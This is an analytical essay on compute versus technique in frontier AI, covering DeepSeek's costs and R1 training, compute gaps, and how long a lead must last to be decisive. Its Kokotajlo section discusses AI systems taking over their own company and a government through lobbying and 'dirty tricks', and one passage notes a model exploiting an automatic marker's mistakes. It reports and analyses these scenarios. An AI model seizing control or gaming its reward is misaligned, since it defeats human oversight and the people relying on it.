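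The 0.79 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. It also lets the researchers convert any other advantage into an equivalent increase in compute. For example, the period effect for models released from mid-2024 onwards was 0.69. Dividing that by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10 to the power of 0.88 is about 7.5. Shared progress since the first period, which ended in September 2023, therefore had about the same effect as 7.5 times the compute.

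They compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to see what had improved the best models. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the whole field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own technique | +0.3 |
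| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, and the remainder is negative because GPT-4.5 scored worse than its compute would predict. The researchers also estimated how much of each model's own score came from compute. They found 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, and concluded that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They thought no company or country was likely to keep a dominant position without better access to compute than its rivals.

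Technique mattered much more below the frontier. Among ten major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and developers' own techniques contributing about equally. The most efficient developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. So companies have valuable know-how of their own, but on this evidence it mainly helps them match older, larger models with less compute.

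### Why the frontier figure is less solid than it looks

The figure of 80 to 90% rests on two models. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, developers' techniques explained 14%, and 47% remained unexplained. The returns to compute were also lower among the larger models from major developers, where a tenfold increase added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, the extra compute in GPT-4.5 would account for about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point improvement, leaving about a third to other causes.

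No one outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-4.5 took. Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimates for the big closed models. They got similar results without those estimates, but that analysis excluded large models from the companies with the most secrets to protect. Their equation implies that OpenAI got about ten times as much out of its compute as a small developer, but the margin of error is so wide that OpenAI may have had no advantage.

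The developer effect is also an average over the whole period. If a discovery put a company ahead for a year before others caught up, much of the benefit would end up in the unexplained remainder, as Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. That remainder is large enough that, among models from the same developer and after allowing for compute and release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

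For a debate about o1, the study's most serious limitation is that its main analysis left out reasoning models. Its data did not cover the compute a model uses while answering, which is substantial for reasoning models. When the ten excluded models, including o1, were added back, the frontier depended less on scale, although compute was still the biggest factor.

R1 shows how much the omission could matter. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro and R1 scored 84.0%. By the equation above, that gain is equivalent to using between four and five times as much training compute, but DeepSeek's reasoning training added about 5%. R1 doubled V3's score on competition mathematics, a gain equivalent to a far larger increase in compute.

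A new method can beat a large increase in compute, at least for a while. This is a problem for anyone who thinks compute explains nearly everything. They can reply that DeepSeek also had OpenAI's reasoning method within months, and that OpenAI's advantage in chips lasted much longer than its advantage in technique. Whether that reply applies to future discoveries depends on how fast they spread.

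### Why a tenfold gap is hard to close

In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI considered whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. The ratio was realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

A poorer company can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI mainly argues that none of these closes the gap unless it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. If a new method doubles what everyone gets from a chip, a company with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of another 100,000, and one with 10,000 gains the equivalent of another 10,000. The ratio is still ten to one, and the absolute gap doubles.

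Inventing better methods is the only one of these routes that could put a poorer company ahead. Scarcity may help, since a company short of chips has more reason to try risky ideas that could save compute. A company planning an enormous training run has more to lose if an unusual design fails. DeepSeek is the obvious example of this succeeding. According to Sanderson and colleagues, its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on better chips and performed no better.

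An elevenfold saving would cancel a tenfold gap in compute. But Meta was a weak point of comparison. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, was still notably ahead of DeepSeek's V3. That same month, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency.

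Epoch AI expected richer companies to innovate faster in general. They can test more ideas, and at the scale where those ideas will be used. Some ideas, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger models. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earned around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed the transformer-based language model, the scaling laws and the reasoning model.

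Copying looks more promising at first, because a company that knows something is possible will put more effort into doing it, even if it knows little about how. For example, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used about half the compute and scored 80.3% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

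If that rumour is right, the secret of o1 gave very little advantage over a rival with similar resources. A poorer rival faced other obstacles besides not knowing the method. Even a company that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would use those months to improve. Leaders can also copy followers, especially easily when the followers publish their work and release their models' weights, and researchers move in both directions.

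Companies that copy others' methods still need a lot of compute for research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute on experiments than on the final training runs of their models. Announcements of new methods usually leave out the settings, the data and the failed attempts, and a method that works on one model may fail on another. DeepSeek tested its reasoning training on a model with 30 billion parameters before using it on the full-sized one, which has 671 billion. A company may therefore need many tests to decide what should go into a single final run.

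Epoch AI took this spending as evidence that copying does not remove most of the cost of research. The evidence would be stronger if the figures separated experiments for copying from experiments for new ideas, because Chinese developers do both.

Epoch AI thought that training on the leaders' outputs was a poorer company's best option and might reduce the compute it needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It did not rule out that a poorer company could catch up through a breakthrough as large as reasoning models, but pointed out that OpenAI had made that one.

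### How far behind a tenth of the compute leaves a company

If methods become four times as efficient every year, as Amodei guessed, a company that has a tenth of the leader's compute and adds none would need about 20 months to reach the leader's present level. If it also quadrupled its compute every year, it would need about 10 months. The second figure is close to the lag that observers reported for Chinese companies in 2026, although not all of them have a tenth of the leaders' compute. In the spring, Second Thoughts estimated the lag at about eight months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

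Some evidence from 2026 counts against this argument. In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that Chinese companies were narrowing the gap in capability by being more efficient, despite having less compute. American federal agencies had accused six of them of training on American models, but analysts did not think that was the only explanation. If Chinese companies keep closing in while the gap in compute stays the same or grows, compute matters less than Epoch AI believes. Epoch AI thought the gap in capability was unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029, because American companies were building data centres with millions of chips and Chinese companies could not easily buy or make as many.

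Test scores can also make a gap in compute look smaller than it is. Suppose the equation from Mertens and colleagues holds and a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 19 |
| 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 99% | 98% | 1 |

In the last row, the follower still makes more than twice as many mistakes as the leader, even though their scores are close. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes about 37% of jobs. One that is right 97.8% of the time, the follower's score before rounding, finishes about 11%.

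*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat, assuming that both benefit from better chips and methods. If a measure of performance has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the gap between the two developers always closes eventually. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. For most measures without a maximum, therefore, the leader keeps or increases its advantage.

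The paper illustrates the difference with two software engineers who use AI. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants it to be accurate. For that engineer, the cheaper model will eventually be nearly as good, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible before it fails, and will always prefer the model with more compute behind it. A decisive advantage would more likely come from abilities of the second kind, such as carrying out very long research projects. But the mathematics concerns the distant future and does not predict how big the gap would be in any particular year.

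### What it cost to follow o1

DeepSeek published most of what is known about the cost of following a leading lab. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours used to train V3, and a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists those used for the reasoning training. In both, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
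|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, the first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Reasoning training in total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

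The V3 figure holds up well, though many people doubted it. V3 has 37 billion parameters active at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or six times the product of those numbers. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, published soon after R1, calculates that DeepSeek's 2,048 chips needed to run at only about 23% of their top speed to finish pretraining in the 55 days it took. It finds the cost, if anything, high for a model of that design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.5 million GPU-hours from general formulas, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million.

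DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of R1 until it published a peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature* later in 2025. Epoch AI had estimated $1 million for the reasoning training, mainly by guessing how many answers the model wrote at each step. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected that DeepSeek had left the figure out because it would reveal how many chips the company really had. DeepSeek eventually gave a figure of $294,000, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate.

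The reasoning model MiniMax-M1 is another example besides R1. MiniMax spent about $530,000 on its reinforcement learning, according to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). The training ran on 512 H800s for three weeks.

How R1's training compute compares with o1's is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of ten times as many for o1. The guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute on the reasoning stage. If so, nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from the ordinary language models that R1 and o1 were built from, and it is hardly any evidence of whether DeepSeek needed less compute to teach a model to reason.

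Prices are an even worse guide. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI thought most of the difference came from OpenAI's profit margin.

### What the $6 million left out

DeepSeek said in the V3 report that its cost total excluded earlier research and experiments. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives mentions hundreds of experiments before the final run. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which DeepSeek priced as if it had rented them by the hour.

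Patel and colleagues tried to estimate the rest. They believed that DeepSeek shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H800 with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that set it up. They thought these included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, the more powerful version that American rules kept out of China. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. One of the main ideas behind V3, a way of reducing the memory a model needs, had taken a team several months to develop.

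These are outsiders' estimates, and people disagree about which chips DeepSeek had. American officials told Reuters that it had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export ban, while Nvidia said it had used lawfully acquired H800s (both statements are in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*). With either 50,000 chips or only the 10,000 H800s, V3 and R1 together used a small share of the computing time available in a year. The share was less than 1% if DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, which could supply 438 million GPU-hours, and about 3% if it had only the H800s.

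Many comparisons in early 2025 set the $6 million DeepSeek spent on a single training run against the hundreds of millions that American executives talked about. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* points out that the American figures probably included hardware, staff and research. V3's cost looks ordinary when compared with that of other single runs. Amodei thought an eighth of the American cost would have been on trend. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $40 million, which fits his "few $10M's", an eighth is $5 million. The Just Security article estimates that a final run for a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost only about $3 million by early 2025.

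Following o1 was therefore cheap for DeepSeek because it had already paid for most of what it needed. When OpenAI showed what o1 could do, DeepSeek had thousands of chips, a skilled team, years of published and unpublished experiments, and a strong language model in preparation. With these in place, matching o1 cost about $300,000 in final training runs, plus experiments for which DeepSeek hasn't given a cost. A company starting from nothing would have had to pay for everything else first, and knowing OpenAI's exact method would have saved it only a small part of the total.

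This makes secrecy a weak defence against well-funded rivals, who can afford to look for the method themselves, and unnecessary against companies too poor to use it. Secrecy would matter most if a method were too hard for rich rivals to rediscover. Patel and colleagues, like Amodei, thought the early gains had been easy, and they expected followers to take longer to match each new capability as companies put more compute into reasoning training.

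## How long a lead must last to be decisive

If followers start taking longer to match each new model, a leader's advantage might last eight months or a year instead of four months. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of even a few months might be decisive, but then found a mistake in his argument.

### Thirty years at industrial speed

Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo applied these ratings to nations' military strength and imagined matches between different periods. He thought Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

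His argument went roughly as follows.

1. In the industrial era, a 30-year lead over everyone else would have been decisive.
2. Nobody got one, because several great powers always stayed close together.
3. Suppose AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. This was a prediction of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.
4. The world would then go through 30 years' worth of industrial-era change in 0.3 to 3 years.
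5. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years might therefore be decisive.
6. Technology projects often have leads that long, and the leading AI project might keep one.

He concluded that if Christiano was right about the pace, there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would at some point be able to take over the world. The shortest lead in his range is about 110 days, less than the 130 days between o1's announcement and R1's release. But that figure applies only if the world is changing 100 times as fast as it did in the industrial era, which it was not in 2024.

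The first step rests on a few military examples, and Kokotajlo said he was no historian. His examples also involve great powers, which already had armies, factories and tens of millions of people. A company would start with none of these and might need a much longer lead.

He used a toy model to argue that a single project could lead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined, which his opponents thought it would have to do. In the model, each project discovers ideas and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use all the published ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more than it does. If having more ideas also makes a project better at finding new ones, its advantage grows even faster.

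The model leaves out leaks, spies and the need to earn money. Kokotajlo expected secrets to get out only slightly faster than today even if research went 10 to 100 times as fast, since the people and institutions keeping them would be much the same. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could support a project for about five years before it had to sell anything that revealed its secrets. He also doubted that rivals could easily pool their research against the leader, and said that if they did, their coalition would itself be a project that might dominate the world.

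### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas, the number of ideas the leader has hoarded that its rival doesn't have. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the same hoard gives a lead only a tenth as long.

He compared two projects that share nothing to two identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still reaches the highway three seconds after the first. In the same way, the first project's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed.

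Real projects share many ideas, so Kokotajlo supposed that the leading project finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public discoveries. The projects are then like two cars in a strong wind that provides 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes the second just as hard. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but they are soon going so fast that the second car covers it in a moment.

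An "industrial year" is the progress the world made in one year of the industrial era, and a decisive lead is 30 industrial years. If a company is three years ahead while the world is still moving at industrial speed, it is three industrial years ahead. If the world then speeds up tenfold, that lead shrinks to 0.3 calendar years. Kokotajlo's original argument assumed that the company would still be three calendar years ahead, which would now require a lead of 30 industrial years. The company would have to make another 27 industrial years of progress and keep it all secret, which he described as almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

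How long that would take depends on the pace of progress and on how much of it the company finds and hides.

| Pace of progress | Share that the leader finds and hides | Time to go from 3 industrial years ahead to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times industrial speed | 10% | 27 years |
| 10 times industrial speed | 30% | 9 years |
| 100 times industrial speed | 10% | 2.7 years |
| 100 times industrial speed | 30% | 11 months |

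These times are optimistic for the leader, because they assume its rivals never learn its secrets and have none of their own. Kokotajlo still thought a company would probably get a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a speed-up lasting several years. By this arithmetic, his claim is plausible at 100 times industrial speed and doubtful at 10 times.

A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo said maybe. He admitted that his range of 0.3 to 3 years was a guess, and wished he had data showing that the lead a country needs had shrunk as ideas came faster. The commenter is probably right, but the original argument still fails because the company would have to build up a hoard of ideas ten times as large.

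Another commenter thought that hoarding secrets would get easier, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that won't speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would help enough. He said only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

Christiano's view was also closer to Kokotajlo's than Kokotajlo had thought. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and expected this to take less and less time as progress sped up. He didn't think a smaller organisation, such as a company, could do it. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the American government, not going to war with the United States. It would do this through lobbying helped by its technology and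 perhaps some dirty tricks, probably after its own AI systems had taken over the company.

If Kokotajlo is right about this, a company wouldn't need an army, just a big enough advantage in persuasion, hacking or planning to get control of one government. The 30-year figure would then be a poor guide to the lead it needs. Nobody knows how big that advantage would have to be, but it could be much smaller than the one needed to win a war.

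### What a six-month lead is worth

The organisation METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person. METR (2026) estimated that the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

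For a leader with a 27-hour horizon, the table shows how far behind a rival would be at different doubling times. The last row is hypothetical.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a 130-day lead | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead | Horizon of a rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
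| 1 month | 19 times | 64 times | 25 minutes |

With the current doubling time, the rival's model can do jobs that take a person about a day, and the leader's can do jobs that take more than three days. That is a useful advantage, especially for research, but it is hard to see how anyone could dominate the world with it. The rival could break long jobs into shorter ones and have people check the results. With a one-month doubling time, the rival's model could do only half-hour jobs, and splitting up the work would be far less useful.

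A doubling time of one month is conceivable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Aschenbrenner had similarly fast progress in mind when he wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" during a rapid intelligence explosion (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He thought a few months might separate AI that is about as good as people from AI that is much better.

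But the same multiple doesn't always mean the same improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models with horizons of 8.5 and 27 hours are well past that range, so the factor of 3.2 between them is less misleading than it would have been two years earlier.

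The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the 3.6-month estimate is off by up to 10%, a six-month lead gives the leader a horizon 2.9 to 3.6 times the rival's. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that shifts both horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their ratio.

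Even a huge advantage in AI takes time to turn into power over other people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a view that military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones. Better AI can design a drone quickly, but building a million of them takes factories, materials and workers, and a rival could catch up in the meantime. A lead of months would be far more dangerous if the leader had a quicker way to win, such as the cyberattacks mentioned in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, which disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.

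A leader might also use its lead to get further ahead, as Amodei suggested. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises American policy for assuming that a temporary lead in speed will become a permanent strategic position. It points out that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China but did not gain a durable lead in capability. This is good evidence about the years up to 2025, but weaker evidence about a period in which the leader's AI does the research.

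### How leaks limit a lead

Kokotajlo's toy model treats an idea as either hoarded or public, but in practice secrets leak gradually. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models gradual leakage to study how the United States and China could agree to pause AI development. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so the follower learns faster the further behind it is.

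Gan's full model lets both sides speed up over time, but the version with constant speeds can be solved by hand. Let *v* be the leader's speed, *r* the speed of the follower's own research, and *d* the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.

- The follower's total speed is *r* + *d* × gap.
- The gap therefore changes by *v* − *r* − *d* × gap each month.
- The gap stops changing when it reaches (*v* − *r*) / *d*.
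- The follower's lag in months is the gap divided by the leader's speed, or (*v* − *r*) / (*d* × *v*).

Gan also gives a formula for how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped improving its models. This is roughly how long a leader would have to use its advantage if it moved all its compute from research to something else. The table sets *d* at 0.1, and its numbers are illustrative. One unit of capability is what a leader with a speed of 1 gains in a month.

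| Case | *v* | *r* | Gap | Lag in months | Months to draw level if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Both research twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 2 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Public ideas speed both up by the same amount | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| The leader becomes 50 times as fast | 50 | 0.5 | 495 | 9.9 | 46 |

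The fourth row represents Kokotajlo's wind, in which public ideas add the same amount to both sides' speeds, so the gap stays the same size and the lag halves. In the second row, both sides' own research doubles in speed and the lag ends up where it started. The lag shrinks at first, because a gap of 5 units is only two and a half months' work for a leader that has just doubled its speed, then recovers over the next year or two as the leader's secret discoveries accumulate. Whether leads shrink as AI speeds up research therefore depends on how much of the extra progress is public.

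The lag can never exceed 1/*d*, which is ten months here, however fast the leader goes, but the gap can grow without limit. In the last row, the lag has about doubled since the start, to less than ten months, while the gap has grown to 99 times its starting size. Measuring only the lag would therefore make the change look small.

Being ahead can also make further progress harder. *Against racing to AGI* cites the argument that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it because the returns to more compute and data are diminishing. If this slowed the leader in the first row from 1 to 0.6 while the follower's own research stayed at 0.5, the lag would fall from 5 months to 1.7.

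The last column overstates the leader's safety because it assumes *r* doesn't grow. A real follower would buy more chips and use its own improving AI to speed up its research. Gan's full model includes both, and in it a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, or only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. This supports the view that compute matters most, since a secret lead gives the leader much less time against a rival with equal compute.

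Gan also notes that the model doesn't show why catching up would matter. In one example, the leader stops for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts and still becomes the first to build AI that is better than human scientists in every field, because its research is much faster. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it before then.

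Gan sets *d* at 10.6% a month, close to the 0.1 used here. Gan got this figure by fitting the model to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the follower starts six months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Under those assumptions, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says nobody has measured this share directly.

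The copying of o1 leaves *d* almost completely open. If DeepSeek worked everything out for itself, *d* was zero and the 130 days reflect only its own research. If it closed 90% of the gap by learning from OpenAI, *d* was about 0.5. Narrowing this range would require knowing how much DeepSeek had to discover and how much OpenAI had already revealed.

Whatever the right figure is, it applies to a product that OpenAI had announced and was selling. If a company hid a new method, its rivals could learn about it only from leaks, spies and people who changed jobs. By Buck's account, OpenAI kept the work behind o1 to itself for ten months, and no rival showed a comparable model in that time. This is the best hint about *d* for a hidden method, and it suggests a low value, but rivals might not have been trying.

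A small change in *d* could greatly change the lag. In the third row of the table, the leader is 7.5 months ahead. If it stops releasing its best models and this lowers *d* from 0.1 to 0.03, the lag grows to nearly 13 months within a year, even though neither side's own research has sped up. The longest possible lag rises from 10 months to 33.

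## What the copiers had to work out

How much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI depends on what was left to discover after September 2024. By then rivals knew that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that more of it gave better results. They didn't know which problems OpenAI had trained the model on, or whether it had scored each step of the reasoning or only the final answer.

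Researchers outside OpenAI had guessed at four methods it might have used to build o1. The easiest was to let the model attempt each problem many times and reward the attempts that reached the right answer. Harder ones included training a second model to mark every step, and searching through possible steps the way Go-playing programs search through moves. After R1 came out, Sasha Rush, who had helped draw up the list, announced that the answer was "just Guess and Check", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On DeepSeek's r1*. Rush could be sure only about DeepSeek's method, but DeepSeek evidently needed nothing more elaborate to match o1.

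DeepSeek did not know this at the start. Its researchers tried marking every step and tried searching, and *DeepSeek-R1* explains why they gave up on both. The steps of an argument are hard to separate, and a model trained against an automatic marker learns to exploit the marker's mistakes. Searching failed because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game. So OpenAI's secrecy led DeepSeek into at least two dead ends, which anyone who read DeepSeek's paper could skip.

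### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, the model that learned to reason without worked examples. The training went like this.

1. DeepSeek took V3 as it was after pretraining, and collected problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers software could check.
2. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A short instruction asked it to reason first and then answer, and to put marks around each part.
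3. Software scored the solutions. In mathematics, a solution got 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. In programming, the software ran the code on test cases. Solutions also earned a reward for using the marks correctly, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.
4. The training procedure made the better solutions in each group of 16 more likely and the worse ones less likely.
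5. DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, with 32 problems each time, so the model learned from about 5.3 million solutions.

For the fourth step DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that its researchers had published before o1 came out. GRPO gives each solution an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (solution's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

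Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and all 16 use the marks correctly, so the reward for format makes no difference. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely, with a stronger push for larger advantages.

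| Right solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each right solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

If only one solution is right, training reinforces it very strongly. But if every solution is wrong, or every one is right, the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems therefore have to be ones the model solves sometimes but not always.

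GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model, and penalises it for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. Its main advantage over PPO, the older standard algorithm, is that it needs less computing power, because PPO also trains a second model of about the same size to predict how well each solution will turn out. When DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual value, but nearly as well with a different value. In that test, knowing to change that setting helped about as much as having the newer algorithm.

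During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the first version of the paper). Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. After 8,200 steps DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution, and the scores jumped.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and it often ignored instructions. DeepSeek fixed these problems in four further stages, starting again from the pretrained V3. The table gives the scores after each stage on the AIME and on tests of following instructions and editing code.

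| Stage | AIME | Instructions | Code editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% | 12.2% |
| 1. Train V3 on a few thousand readable worked examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 6.7% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for sticking to one language | 74.0% | 72.0% | 25.6% |
| 3. Train V3 afresh on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 44.8% |
| 4. Reinforcement learning that also rewards helpful and harmless answers | 79.8% | 83.3% | 53.3% |

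R1-Zero wrote first drafts of the worked examples used in stage 1. People rewrote some of them in a more natural style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. About 600,000 of the examples used in stage 3 were correct solutions from the stage 2 model. The others covered tasks such as writing and translation.

All this work added less than two points to the AIME score. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, R1-Zero scored 75.8%, level with o1 and better than R1. So plain guess and check had already matched o1's reasoning in mathematics and science. The later stages mostly turned the result into a product, though they also greatly improved its programming.

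### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek was much more open than OpenAI, but it did not publish everything needed to repeat its work. The commentator 1a3orn, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that DeepSeek's paper contained almost nothing about the reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a set of tasks and a way to score attempts at them. It can be as simple as a list of sums with answers or as complicated as a mock website where the model has to order a meal. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) of the Alan Turing Institute, in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, found it frustrating that DeepSeek gave no details of its training data.

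A longer version of the paper fills some of the gaps. It lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because software could not easily tell whether they were right. Programming contest sites keep their test cases private, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated new ones. DeepSeek then threw out tests that correct solutions failed and chose, from the rest, tests that caught wrong solutions.

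Several things are still missing:

- **The problems.** The longer paper promises the data but gives "xxx" where the address should be.
- **The training software.** DeepSeek released code for running R1. It described the system that trained R1 only in words.
- **V3's training text.** DeepSeek says that it came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with a lot of mathematics and code.

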